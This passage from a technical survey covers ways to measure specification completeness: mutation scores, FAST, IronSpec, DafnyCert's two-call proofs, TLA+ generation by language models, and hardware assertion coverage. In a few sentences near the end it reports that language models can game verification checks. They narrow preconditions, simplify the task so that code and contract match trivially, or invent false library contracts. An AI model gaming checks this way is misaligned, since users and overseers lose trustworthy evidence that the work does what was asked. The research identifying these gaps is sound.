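where M is the set of mutants, T is the set of test inputs, and c(i) is the output of mutant c on input i.

When GPT-4 was prompted for a full postcondition, its correct answers rejected 85% of the mutants on average, compared with 52% when it was prompted for only one aspect of the behaviour. On the mutants that GPT-3.5 had produced by accident, the averages were 81% and 40%. Deliberate errors are apparently easier to catch, so including them raises the score.

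The team also sorted 900 of GPT-4's simpler postconditions by type. Nearly half checked the type of the result, such as whether it is an integer. These rejected only 14% of the accidental mutants, compared with 82% for postconditions stating that part of the result equals some expression. Both models are now several generations old, but a score based on accidental errors is still harder to inflate.

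Mutants of this kind help find contracts that permit a plausible misreading of the task. A model that misunderstands a request writes a whole program around the misunderstanding, and a single change to the correct program may not produce anything similar. However, the set contains only the mistakes one model happened to make, and when a problem has four mutants, each one moves the score by 25 percentage points.

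Endres and colleagues also tested postconditions on human-made bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects. GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, wrote postconditions that accepted the fixed code and rejected the buggy code for 64 of 525 bugs, or 12%. This is far below the scores on mutants, which cover only correct postconditions for small, well-described functions. The Java projects had more complex functions and fewer correct postconditions, so the gap does not show how realistic the mutants were.

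### Where the 39.5% figure comes from

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) gave three models the descriptions of the same 164 problems and asked for preconditions as well as postconditions. They then tested the resulting contracts on the mutants from Endres and colleagues. Of the GPT-5 contracts that raised no false alarm, 39.5% rejected every mutant.

A contract counted as sound if CrossHair, a tool that analyses a Python program's possible executions, found no violation in the correct program within 60 seconds. Of the contracts from GPT-5 Chat, 81.1% were sound. When the prompt asked only for postconditions, 13.0% were, mainly because the models left out assumptions about the input. For a function that finds the largest prime factor of n, for example, CrossHair tried n = 1 and reported a bug in correct code.

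The 39.5% figure was measured on test inputs already known to trigger each mutant's fault. When CrossHair had to find such an input itself, the figure fell to 29.9%, which is closer to what a user of the verifier would experience.

Second, the denominator of the 39.5% is unclear. The caption of the results table gives it as sound contracts, while the text gives it as all generated contracts. The text also attributes the very low figure for the postcondition-only prompt, 7.3%, to how few of those outputs were sound, which makes sense only if the denominator includes unsound contracts. In that case, about 49% of the sound contracts rejected every mutant (39.5 divided by 81.1), and the usual description of the finding understates it.

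Rejecting every mutant is also a strict standard, since a contract can fail it by missing one mutant out of 233. CrossHair caught 73.0% of the mutants overall with the sound GPT-5 contracts.

### Searching for mutants that survive

When a specification is fairly strong, most random changes to the program fail verification, and each attempt may take minutes. *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, by Ji and Xu, describes FAST, a tool that searches for changes that still pass. The work is also part of Ji's thesis, *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (2023).

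FAST borrows its method from fuzzing. It changes the program, runs the verifier, and checks the errors. If a mutant eliminates some of its parent's errors or causes errors not seen before, FAST keeps it and changes it further. Each generation should come closer to passing the verifier.

The tool also runs the project's tests on each mutant to help decide whether a gap is a mistake or intentional. The four combinations have different meanings:

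| | Mutant passes the tests | Mutant fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutant verifies** | It may be equivalent, the specification may allow it on purpose, or both the specification and the tests may have a gap | The specification has a gap |
| **Mutant fails to verify** | The tests may have a gap, or only the proof may have broken | This is the expected result for a faulty program |

Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the smart contracts of the Diem payment network. The code had only 404 places to change, so they could try one change at each without a guided search. Sixteen mutants survived, and 13 revealed gaps in the specification. In one, the program no longer increased an account's sequence number after a transaction. That number prevents an attacker from submitting the same transaction twice, but the specification did not require it to change. A unit test did check for the increase, and it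 failed on this mutant. Of the three harmless survivors, one was equivalent to the original program. The other two changed one of two zeros that the program multiplies together, so the product was still zero.

The second target was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It had 6,772 places where the search could make a change. In 72 hours, the guided search found 348 survivors. The researchers examined 22 of them, giving priority to those that failed a test, and confirmed 21 gaps. Because of that selection, 21 out of 22 can't be used to estimate the proportion of gaps among all 348.

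Across both projects, all 23 examined survivors that failed a test revealed real gaps, and so did 11 of the 15 that passed. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a gap in the specification, but a gap may exist even if the survivor passes.

The search is most useful for gaps that no single change can expose. In s2n, two changes together disabled the check that a block of memory is valid before the program clears it, but either change alone failed verification. Only nine of the 348 survivors combined changes in different places, while 327 needed one attempt at one place. Ji and Xu do not compare the search with random mutation over the same amount of time, so it is hard to say how much the guidance helped.

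### Changing the specification instead of the program

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mutates the specification instead of the program. Suppose a program returns x + 1, and its postcondition requires only that the result r satisfy r ≥ x. Changing ≥ to > gives a stronger postcondition, which the program still satisfies. The original postcondition therefore permits a result of x, which the program never returns.

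IronSpec starts from a program already proved to meet its specification and generates all the specifications that differ from the original by one operator. It discards those equivalent to or weaker than the original, since the program is certain to meet them. Then it discards vacuous ones and reruns the proof on the rest. If the proof succeeds for several, it shows the developer the strongest.

Goldweber and colleagues chose this approach partly because specifications are shorter than programs, so there are fewer mutants. A prover can also often determine whether one logical formula is weaker than another, which removes most of the equivalent mutants that people would otherwise have to inspect. However, as Ji and Xu point out, the tests can no longer help decide whether a gap is intended, because the program has not changed. The developer therefore has to judge each case.

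The team tested IronSpec on 14 Dafny specifications, including six from open-source verified systems, and found ten bugs across those six. Five of the bugs came from a part of IronSpec that is much simpler than mutation testing. It reports any inputs or outputs in a contract that the postconditions never mention, and it does not run the verifier. Amaral and colleagues count two faults that IronSpec found by mutation.

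Two of the bugs from the simple check were in Amazon's encryption library. The contracts for its main `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` methods would have accepted a program that returned a single zero byte for every input. The actual code appeared correct, so nobody using the library would have noticed the flaw in the contracts.

### How to read a score

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, introduced FormalBench, which has 700 Java programs. Models write specifications for them in JML, a verifier checks these against the code, and a mutation tool with fixed operators measures completeness. A selection of the results shows why the score is misleading on its own:

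| Model and prompt | Specifications verified | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B, no examples | 0.1% | 100% |
| CodeLlama 34B, with examples | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 12.6% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 13.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with examples and step-by-step guidance | 16.6% | 89.6% |

CodeLlama's perfect score seems to rest on one program, because 0.1% of 700 is less than one and rejecting mutants is meaningful only when the specification accepts the original program. As with Ayon and Ahmed's averages, completeness scores are comparable only if the models specified the same programs. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), which has models formalise eligibility rules in Dafny, also reports its mutation results separately from its results on verification and agreement.

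Le-Cong and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Annotators read 20 specifications and judged eight complete and 12 incomplete. The complete ones rejected 91% of the mutants on average, and the incomplete ones 77%. When two incomplete specifications were compared, the one the annotators judged more complete usually had the higher score. The score therefore reflects completeness to some extent, but a specification can reject three quarters of its mutants and still have a gap that a reader can see.

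**Equivalent mutants lower the score.** They made up 55% of the survivors that Amaral and colleagues inspected. FormalBench filters its mutants with a tool that recognises common kinds of equivalence in Java. In a sample of 232 mutants that remained after filtering, only three (1.3%) were equivalent, which leaves few for people to sort out. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 1.3% is a share of all mutants in the sample, not just of survivors. Amaral and colleagues plan to look for similar filters for Dafny.

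**Easy mutants raise the score.** A mutation score depends on the choice of mutants, just as a wrong-output score depends on the choice of tests. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) presents a system that proves programs correct by inventing contracts for the libraries they call, then testing those contracts. The tests caught ordinary mutants, so the paper introduces 30 harder ones whose faults occur only on rarely used paths. One, for example, inserts a negative number into a collection meant to hold positive numbers. The tests missed all 30 faults, and in one configuration the system "verified" 11 of the faulty programs by inventing false library contracts. This is not a mutation score, since the contracts were not fixed in advance, but it shows how much a result can depend on the difficulty of the mutants.

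**Some faults never appear among the mutants.** Ji and Xu introduce incomplete specifications with a function that adds one to every element of a list. The specification requires each element of the result to be one larger than before but doesn't constrain the length, so a faulty version that also removes the last element satisfies it. FAST could not have found this gap with its own operators, because none of them inserts a new statement. A score of 100% means only that the specification rejects every fault those operators produced.

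**A mutant can fail verification even when the contract permits its result.** Suppose a method adds up an array of natural numbers, and its contract requires only that the result be at least zero. The loop invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the elements so far. A mutant that skips an element breaks this invariant, so verification fails and the mutant counts as rejected. But the contract, which is all that callers can rely on, permits the mutant's result. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part of the specification, so their scores can include such rejections. Ji and Xu acknowledge the same problem in FAST, where an outdated invariant can hide a gap in the specification. Changes to a loop can also prevent the verifier from proving that it terminates, and that failure doesn't show whether the postcondition rules out the mutant's result.

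Endres and colleagues evaluated the postcondition on test outputs, which avoids failed proofs but covers only the inputs in the tests. One could also check each rejected mutant for an input on which it violates the contract, though this takes more computation. Silva and colleagues measured how well mutation scores predict which Dafny contracts are weak, using proofs about the contracts themselves as the standard.

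## Proving that a specification allows only one output

Scores based on wrong outputs or mutants depend on which faults someone tried. A verifier can check, for all inputs at once, whether the contract ever permits two different outputs for the same input. A specification is weak if it does so for at least one permitted input, and strong if it permits exactly one output for every permitted input.

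### Calling a method twice

To prove that a specification is strong, one writes a second method, a harness, that calls the first method twice on the same input. Here is a harness for `Larger`, which returns the larger of two numbers:

```dafny
method LargerTwice(a: int, b: int)
{
  var first := Larger(a, b);
  var second := Larger(a, b);
  assert first == second;
}
```

Both calls return the same number when this program runs, but the proof can use only the contract, as in the `Abs` example. If the contract requires only that the result be at least a and at least b, the proof fails, because for 3 and 5 one call could return 5 and the other 6. If the contract also requires the result to equal a or b, the only result allowed for 3 and 5 is 5, and the proof succeeds.

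For any precondition P and postcondition Q, the verifier has to prove:

for all x, y₁, y₂: P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂

If this holds, each permitted input has at most one permitted output. It would also hold for a contradictory postcondition, which permits no output. Ordinary verification rules that case out by proving that the contract permits the output the method returns. Together, the two proofs show that for every input satisfying P, the contract permits the method's output and no other.

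The formula is also true if no input satisfies P, so DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, also runs the `assert false` test on the harness.

Self-composition is the general technique of comparing two copies of one system. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to check that state machines written by language models always go through the same states when given the same sequence of inputs. This check also detects machines with a missing initial value.

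*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a language in which a person writes only specifications, and a model writes the program and the proofs. A function compiles only with a proof that its specification permits exactly one output for every permitted input. The model therefore can't influence what the function returns, although it could still write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs.

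### What a failed proof means

A failed proof does not show that a specification is weak, because the verifier may have missed a valid proof. The method `addPairwise` in DafnyCert's dataset returns the sums of neighbouring elements in a list. Its contract is strong because it fixes the length of the result and the value of every element. Dafny still fails to prove that any two results that satisfy the contract are equal, because it does not infer that two sequences with the same length and the same elements are the same sequence. With a few lines of hints, Dafny can complete the proof.

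The result also depends on how the harness is written. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,389 programming problems, introduced an earlier version of the check, which Silva and colleagues call VEB-Check. It calls the method only once and replaces the other call with an arbitrary value that the contract is assumed to accept. The verifier must then prove that the method returns the same value. The logic is the same, but Dafny has fewer facts about an arbitrary value than about a returned one. For example, it may be unable to prove that an array existed before the call. VEB-Check therefore fails on a method that squares every element of an array, even though the contract is strong. DafnyCert's two-call version avoids this problem.

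Zeng and colleagues ran their check on 50 expert-written Dafny programs and examined 14 that they considered faulty. Two had failed ordinary verification, and the team attributed the other 12 cases to ambiguous specifications. Some of these gaps were real. For example, a method that always returns true would have satisfied the contract for checking whether an array is sorted. Another case looks like a false alarm. The team repaired the contract for a method that reverses part of an array in place by adding a clause that requires the array's length to stay the same. A Dafny array's length can never change, so this clause excludes nothing and apparently only restored a fact that the check had lost.

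The critic agent in SpecAgent, by Ma and colleagues, uses a harness with two calls but compares only the return values. If the proof fails, the agent receives the unproved claim and any counterexample from the verifier, which can help it decide what to strengthen. Ma and colleagues treat the failure as evidence of a weak specification, which is reasonable in a repair loop because a false alarm mostly leads to an unnecessary repair attempt. They measured the benefit of the whole critique stage, so it is unclear how much this check contributes.

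### A second program as evidence of weakness

In Spec-Harness, Misu and colleagues try to prove both a claim and its opposite, so that they don't have to draw conclusions from a failed proof. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, they count the check as undecided. For the formula above, the opposite claim is that some input has two permitted outputs, which one can prove by finding such an input and two outputs permitted for it.

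DafnyCert looks for a second program that verifies against the same contract, and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. One of its examples is a method that takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a person can climb, and returns the smallest number of rungs to add so that the person can reach the top. VeriEquivBench labels the method's specification strong, although the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462. Replacing its whole body with `result := 0` produces a program that also verifies but returns 0.

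The input is a necessary part of the evidence, since a mutant that verifies may be equivalent to the original program.

DafnyCert tries the two-call proof first. If that fails, it generates mutants with operators from MutDafny and some new ones, and keeps those that verify. It then runs them and the original program on up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition. Random inputs rarely satisfy a restrictive precondition, such as one that requires a strictly increasing array, so DafnyCert recognises common kinds of precondition and constructs suitable inputs directly. This raised the share of methods with at least one usable input from 87.8% to 96.4%. The search for a second program stops after 300 seconds.

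DafnyCert outputs a certificate, which is a Dafny file containing either the proof of strength or the second program and the input. A separate validator confirms that the original method and contract are unchanged, rejects files that skip part of the proof, and runs Dafny again. A bug in the search can therefore cause DafnyCert to miss a certificate but not to pass a false one. Users only have to trust the validator and Dafny, including its compiler if the certificate involves running programs.

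### What DafnyCert found in 3,910 methods

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,692 methods from VeriEquivBench and 218 from Dafny-Synthesis, an older set of Dafny programs written by language models. They left out 2,880 other methods, 2,612 because Dafny could not verify them. Of the 3,910 specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. Weak specifications made up 89% of those from VeriEquivBench and 23% of those from Dafny-Synthesis.

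DafnyCert automatically certified 3,570 of the 3,910 methods (91.3%), 515 with strong specifications and 3,055 with weak ones. Of the other 340, the researchers certified four by hand and gave 336 to a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent produced valid certificates for all 336, taking at most ten attempts on each, and cost about $90 in total. The researchers estimate that using the agent for every method would have cost about $1,050.

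Of the remaining 340 specifications, 72 were strong and 268 were weak. The two-call proofs for the strong ones had failed after a median of only 3.7 seconds, so more computing time would probably not have helped. The completed proofs needed a median of 32 extra lines, and 59 of the 72 used a recursive lemma. For 107 of the weak ones, DafnyCert had found no input that satisfied the precondition.

Many of the weak specifications were extremely weak. In a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, 431 had weak specifications. For 69% of those, replacing the whole method body with default values, as in the ladder example, was enough to expose the weakness. This check resembles the test by Breen and colleagues with programs that do no work, and it used only 0.6% of the mutants that the full set of operators generates.

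The team then compared DafnyCert with VEB-Check and ProofPulse, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. ProofPulse classifies a specification as strong if its proof uses every line of the program.

| | VEB-Check | ProofPulse | DafnyCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong specifications it called weak | 108 | 167 | 61 |
| Weak specifications it called strong | 0 | 393 | 21 |
| Methods without an answer | 262 | 65 | 16 |
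| Correlation with the certified labels | 0.657 | 0.488 | 0.900 |
| Computing time | 2.1 hours | 4.2 hours | 58.0 hours |

The correlation is 1 if every answer is right and 0 if the answers are no better than chance. Missing answers count as errors. DafnyCert spent most of its time verifying mutants, while the 515 automatic proofs of strength took 0.3 hours in total. The researchers' computer ran up to 12 methods at once, so the 58 hours of running time took about 4.8 hours to complete.

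VEB-Check cannot prove that a specification is weak, so the comparison counts a specification as weak whenever VEB-Check fails to prove it strong. This guess was right for 3,087 of 3,195 methods. On the methods for which all three tools returned a result, the correlation was 0.884 for VEB-Check and 0.923 for DafnyCert, so VEB-Check did almost as well with fewer resources.

Guessing that a specification is weak when its proof fails works here because 85% of these specifications are weak. DafnyCert's two-call proof also failed for 12% of the strong ones. If 85% of the specifications were strong instead and the proof still failed for 12% of those, about two in five failures would come from strong specifications. As a system like SpecAgent improves its contracts, more of them become strong, and a failed proof becomes a less reliable reason to keep strengthening them.

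### Mutation scores on the unresolved cases

If DafnyCert finds no certificate, it falls back on the mutation score and classifies a specification as strong only if the specification rejects every mutant. It used this fallback for 324 methods, where the correlation with the certified labels was just 0.0968. Of the 292 specifications it labeled weak, about 79% were weak, compared with 78% of all 324. Only 11 of the 32 specifications it labeled strong were actually strong.

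Equivalent mutants caused most of the errors about strong specifications, keeping 61 of the 72 below a perfect score. Conversely, 21 weak specifications scored 100% because no operator produced a mutant that verified. Lowering the threshold to 83% would raise the correlation to 0.6955, but the team found that threshold using the certified labels, so it may not work as well on other programs.

These 324 methods are the hardest cases, because DafnyCert had already removed every specification for which it found a proof of strength or a surviving mutant with a different output. The figure of 0.0968 therefore applies to these cases and not to mutation scores in general, but it is a good reason not to treat a perfect mutation score as proof that a specification is strong.

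### Labels that turned out to be wrong

In VeriEquivBench, the labels "strong" and "weak" describe how a specification was made. For each problem, Claude 4 Sonnet first translated the description into a specification, which did not have to verify. The model then used that specification, along with the description and a Python solution, to write Dafny code that did verify. Zeng and colleagues labeled the first specification "strong" and the one in the verified code "weak".

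Silva and colleagues checked these labels only on files with a single method, because the benchmark labels whole files. Of the 359 specifications labeled strong, 252 (70.2%) were weak. Of the 1,175 labeled weak, 88 were strong. Two of the researchers compared ten of those 88 with the problem descriptions, and all ten matched. For five of the ten, the version the benchmark labeled strong had no postcondition.

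The 70.2% covers only specifications whose code passed verification. Code is easier to verify against a weak specification, so the share may be lower among all the specifications that VeriEquivBench labels strong.

In the Dafny-Synthesis study, *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and PaLM-2 to solve 178 programming problems in Dafny. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the postconditions of each verified method were strong, weak or wrong. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. One weak postcondition, for a method that interleaves three lists of equal length, required only that the result be three times as long as the first list.

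Nevertheless, DafnyCert showed that 19 of the specifications they had labelled strong, about one in ten, were weak. High agreement shows that two people apply a standard in the same way, but they can still overlook the same gap.

### When a specification should permit several outputs

Some contracts are weak on purpose. A route planner may return any valid route, and a program that sorts customers by age may put customers of the same age in any order. Requiring one order would rule out good programs, including faster ones. A weak contract can still be complete, as is the contract for Lahiri's task about shared elements.

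Several of the specifications that Zeng and colleagues judged ambiguous may be of this kind. One method returns the even numbers in an array, and its contract does not specify their order. Another looks for the first odd number and returns a position, along with a flag for whether it found one. The original contract did not specify the position when there was no odd number, so the team added a clause requiring it to equal the array's length. A caller that checks the flag first does not need this clause, which would reject a program that returns −1 instead.

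DafnyCert does not determine whether a specification allows several outputs on purpose, but its certificates make that easier to judge. Anyone who sees that a contract permits both 462 and 0 for the same ladder will recognise a mistake, while [2, 4] and [4, 2] may both be acceptable lists of even numbers. Feng and colleagues note that typical LeetCode problems have a single intended output. Most of the weak specifications in VeriEquivBench, which is based largely on LeetCode, are therefore probably real gaps.

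Djinnlang has a separate construct, the relation, for specifications that may permit several outputs. Henniger and colleagues use a relation to describe the valid ways to complete a Sudoku grid, since some grids have more than one solution. A relation has no executable code, so a function that uses it still needs a specification that allows only one output.

The two-call proof could also require equivalent outputs instead of identical ones. Feng and Sergey propose letting users define which outputs count as equivalent in wrong-output tests, and that would work here too. For a shortest-route planner, the verifier would have to prove that both calls return valid routes of the same length. Someone would have to choose a suitable definition of equivalence, and one that is too loose would hide gaps in the specification.

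DafnyCert also assumes that a program always returns the same output for the same input, so it can't assess randomised programs, such as one that shuffles a deck of cards, whose contracts have to permit many outputs.

### When a strong specification is still wrong

The two-call proof does not test whether the precondition excludes too many inputs. Suppose a contract for a method that returns the largest element of an array requires only that the result be an element of the array. This contract is weak because it permits both 3 and 1 for [3, 1]. Adding the precondition that the array has exactly one element makes the contract strong, but it no longer applies to arrays of any other length. A model rewarded for strong specifications could learn to narrow preconditions in this way.

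A specification can also allow only one output and still be wrong. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for the number of ways to arrange n players in a tournament bracket. The model wrote a program that returns 2ⁿ⁻¹, with a contract requiring exactly that value. This is the number of possible outcomes of n − 1 matches, not the number of arrangements. The program meets the contract and the contract allows only one output, so both proofs succeed. DafnyCert found a similar case in Dafny-Synthesis. The human judges had called the specification weak, but it allowed only one output, which was not the one in the task description.

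Models can pass the check by solving an easier problem than the one they were given. For example, a program that always returns 1 and a contract that requires the result to be 1 match perfectly. Zeng and colleagues tested three leading models on new problems they created for their benchmark. GPT-5 did best, producing code and a specification that provably matched for 2.65% of the problems, with four attempts at each. Many of these solutions had simplified the task, and none of the models produced a matching pair that also satisfied the request. These are 2025 models, so the low success rate is out of date, but a more capable model could still simplify the task in the same way.

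Henniger and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: stating the same requirement in several different ways. If one version contains a mistake, the clauses may contradict each other, and then the proof that a permitted output exists fails. This doesn't help if every version contains the same misunderstanding, which is likely when one model writes them all from the same reading of the request.

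## Temporal-logic specifications and hardware assertions, and how their coverage is measured

A contract describes how the output of a single call relates to its input. Circuits, servers and network protocols keep running, and the order of events matters, so their specifications describe sequences of states. Such a specification is sound if it accepts every correct sequence and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Most deliberately permit many sequences. For example, a server may be allowed to answer after one step or after five. Proving that only one behaviour is possible is therefore rarely the right test, so hardware engineers instead measure coverage, which is how much of the design their specification depends on.

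### One sentence in three notations

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to ordinary logic. `G p` means that p holds now and at every later step, `F p` that it holds now or at some later step, and `X p` that it holds at the next step. TLA+ is a language for describing whole systems, in which `[]` stands for G and `<>` for F. SystemVerilog assertions are conditions on a circuit's signals, which a tool evaluates at each tick of the clock. Here is "every request is eventually answered" in all three:

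```text
LTL             G (req -> F ack)
TLA+            [](req => <>ack)
SystemVerilog   assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> s_eventually ack);
```

The requirement that every request eventually gets an answer is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. No finite run can violate it, because the answer might still come. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two devices using the same wire at once, and a violation occurs at a definite moment. Circuit designers often replace liveness with a deadline. For example, `req |-> ##[1:4] ack` requires an answer one to four clock cycles after the request. This is a safety property, because four cycles without an answer violate it.

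A specification that only forbids bad events usually accepts a system that does nothing. For example, a circuit that never grants access satisfies the rule that two devices must not have access at once. This is the temporal version of the sorting program that returns an empty list, and ruling it out requires a liveness property or a deadline.

An implication can also hold only because its trigger never occurs. The property with the deadline applies only in cycles where `req` is high. If its trigger were instead `state == 5`, in a circuit whose state only ranges from 0 to 3, the property would hold on every run whatever the circuit did, and the tool would report a proof as usual. Someone has to check separately whether the trigger can occur, as with the unreachable assertions that Kani lists.

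A TLA+ specification usually describes the system itself as well as its properties. This one describes a server with at most three unanswered requests:

```text
Init   == pending = 0
Send   == pending < 3 /\ pending' = pending + 1
Answer == pending > 0 /\ pending' = pending - 1
Next   == Send \/ Answer
```

The symbols `/\` and `\/` mean "and" and "or", and a prime marks a variable's value in the next state. The system starts as `Init` describes, and each step either follows `Next` or changes nothing. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, explores every reachable state of a finite version and checks invariants such as `pending <= 3`. The author has to add a fairness condition on `Answer` to guarantee that the server ever answers, because otherwise the system may stop changing at any moment.

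A language model that writes TLA+ can describe a system that allows the wrong steps, or state properties that are too weak. For example, if `Next` leaves every variable unchanged, every invariant that holds at the start holds forever, and TLC accepts the specification.

### From plain language to TLA+

Amazon has used TLA+ since 2011 on services such as DynamoDB and S3, but language models have little public TLA+ code to learn from. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) estimate that a few hundred modules are public. They gave 25 open-weight models the comments that accompany 26 published specifications, using four prompting methods. They ran every output through a parser, then checked those that parsed with the TLC model checker.

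| What the prompt contained | Parsed, of 650 | Passed TLC, of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples | 173 | 0 |
| Three examples, plus guidance on each part of a specification | 162 | 56 |
| The beginning and end of the real specification | 92 | 0 |
| The first half of the real specification | 80 | 0 |

At best, 26.6% of the outputs parsed and 8.6% passed model checking, and these two figures come from different prompts. The paper's breakdown of the failures does not support its conclusion that only the guided prompt produces correct specifications. It attributes 97–99% of the TLC failures under the other three prompts to the testing set-up, such as modules that TLC could not find. The five proprietary models received only the three examples, and all five had some specifications pass.

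The 8.6% is also hard to interpret. Of the 122 TLC failures under the guided prompt, 110 involved an invalid configuration file, the file that specifies which constants and properties TLC should use. Such a failure doesn't show that the system description was wrong. Many of the parsing failures were equally superficial. Models wrote ∧ where TLA+ needs `/\`, ended lines with semicolons, or left out the line that closes a module, which happened in more than 243 of the guided outputs. A short script could repair most of these.

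Surprisingly, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 passed TLC on 14 of the 26 specifications with guidance, while the 70-billion-parameter version passed on none. Only three of the larger model's outputs parsed, so the result may reflect formatting more than understanding.

GPT-5 was the strongest proprietary model. All 26 of its specifications parsed and seven passed TLC. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's specifications, 24 parsed and three passed. These 2025 models had one attempt and no feedback from TLC, and the loops described earlier suggest that feedback would help. Specula, which won a 2025 contest for AI tools around TLA+, feeds TLC's errors back while it derives specifications from code, but its specification of Raft still took about an hour and a half of manual work.

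A newer benchmark, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It contains 403 specifications, each with a configuration that TLC can run over the full set of reachable states. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, and 26% when the prompt included the names that the configuration refers to. Open models reached at most 1%. The ten-point gain means that a sizeable share of the specifications marked incorrect had failed because their names did not match the configuration, and may have described the system well enough. Even with the names supplied, about three quarters were still wrong.

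TLC checks a specification only against the properties in its configuration, so a pass means little if those properties are weak. As SysMoBench showed, a specification can pass such checks and still disagree with the real code.

There is less evidence about plain LTL. Bisharat and colleagues cite 2022 work by Hahn and others in which models did worse as the target language moved from regular expressions through first-order logic to LTL. That result is too old to describe current models. In recent work, LTL is mostly an intermediate step in producing assertions about circuits.

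### From design documents to circuit assertions

Engineers describe a circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how values move between registers at each clock cycle. A language model can write assertions from the design document alone, before this code exists, or later with the code in view. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model without the code has to guess which signals and delays the document refers to, and that assertions written with the code in view fit the circuit better but may reproduce its bugs.

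AssertCoder, the system that Tian, Ci and colleagues (2025) present in *AssertCoder*, works from the document. It extracts facts about each signal from text, tables, formulas and timing diagrams, and translates the diagrams into LTL operators with time limits. A model then builds each assertion in four steps:

1. It separates the requirement into a trigger, a consequence and a time window. In the paper's example, the trigger is that `read_req` is high and `arbiter_grant` is low, the consequence is that `read_valid` goes high, and the window is two to four cycles later, for at least two cycles.
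2. It chooses a pattern, here an implication.
3. It translates the window into `##[2:4] read_valid[*2]`.
4. It assembles the assertion:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (read_req && !arbiter_grant) |-> ##[2:4] read_valid[*2]);
```

Small timing errors are easy to make, and the prompt for reading diagrams has one in an example that the model is supposed to imitate. The English sentence in the example requires `irq_flag` to become high within one cycle after `ien` goes high and to stay high for six cycles. The accompanying formula is `ien => F[0:1] irq_flag && G[0:5] irq_flag`. Its second half requires the flag to be high immediately, so a circuit that raises it one cycle later satisfies the sentence but violates the formula, which makes the specification unsound. Nesting the operators, as in `F[0:1] G[0:5] irq_flag`, would express the sentence correctly.

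A formal verifier for circuits, such as the commercial tool JasperGold, tries to prove that the design satisfies each assertion. Trivial assertions are easy to prove, so researchers also measure coverage.

### Coverage on a small circuit

The following circuit shares a resource between two requesters. If both ask at once, the one that was not served last time gets it.

```systemverilog
module arbiter(input clk, rst, req0, req1, output gnt0, gnt1);
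  reg  turn;
  wire any = req0 | req1;
  wire sel = (req0 & req1) ? turn : req1;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) turn <= 0;
    else if (any) turn <= !sel;
  assign gnt0 = any & !sel;
  assign gnt1 = any & sel;
endmodule
```

The code computes five signals: `any`, `sel`, `turn`, `gnt0` and `gnt1`. Suppose the only assertion is that both requesters never get the resource at once:

```systemverilog
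assert property (@(posedge clk) !(gnt0 && gnt1));
```

Cone-of-influence coverage counts the logic that could affect an assertion. A tool finds this logic by tracing backwards from the assertion's signals through everything that feeds them. Both grants depend on `any` and `sel`, and `sel` depends on `turn`, so all five signals are in the cone and the assertion scores 100%.

Proof coverage counts only the logic that the proof used. Here the proof uses only the last two assignments. `gnt0` requires `sel` to be 0 and `gnt1` requires it to be 1, so they can't both be high, however the circuit computes `sel`. Proof coverage is therefore two signals out of five, or 40%. The assertion would hold whatever the other three signals did. For example, if `any` were always 0, neither requester would ever get the resource, but the assertion would still hold. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026)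 uses a similar assertion, that at most one bit of a signal is set, to show that a proof can use only a small part of a large cone.

Adding a second assertion raises the score. If requester 1 has to wait, it must be served in the next cycle, provided that it is still asking:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (req1 && !gnt1) ##1 req1 |-> gnt1);
```

The proof of this assertion uses every signal except `gnt0`, so the two assertions together reach 100% on both measures. They are still incomplete. If a fault fixes `sel` at 1, requester 1 wins every time and requester 0 never gets the resource, yet both assertions hold. The one about waiting holds because requester 1 never has to wait, so its trigger never occurs. Proof coverage shows that a proof uses a piece of logic, but not that the assertions determine what that logic does.

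Formal coverage combines proof coverage with a check of which behaviour the tool could reach with permitted inputs. For example, if an engineer told the tool to assume that the two requests never coincide, the turn-taking logic would never matter, and formal coverage could reveal that.

All of these start from the circuit. One can also start from the design document, split it into individual requirements, and count how many have a matching assertion. Suppose the document for the arbiter requires that grants never overlap, that no requester waits more than one cycle, and that requester 0 wins the first tie after a reset. The two assertions cover the rule about overlap, half of the rule about waiting, and nothing about resets. The count depends on how carefully a person or tool does the matching, because a careless match would count the rule about waiting as fully covered.

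Coverage percentages can also mislead because their denominators change. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From Indiscriminate to Targeted*, note that JasperGold computes several coverage figures within the cone of the assertions it receives, so an assertion set that involves only a small part of the circuit can score well on that part. To compare sets, the researchers divide by the largest cone any set reached in the same experiment, which is still not the whole design.

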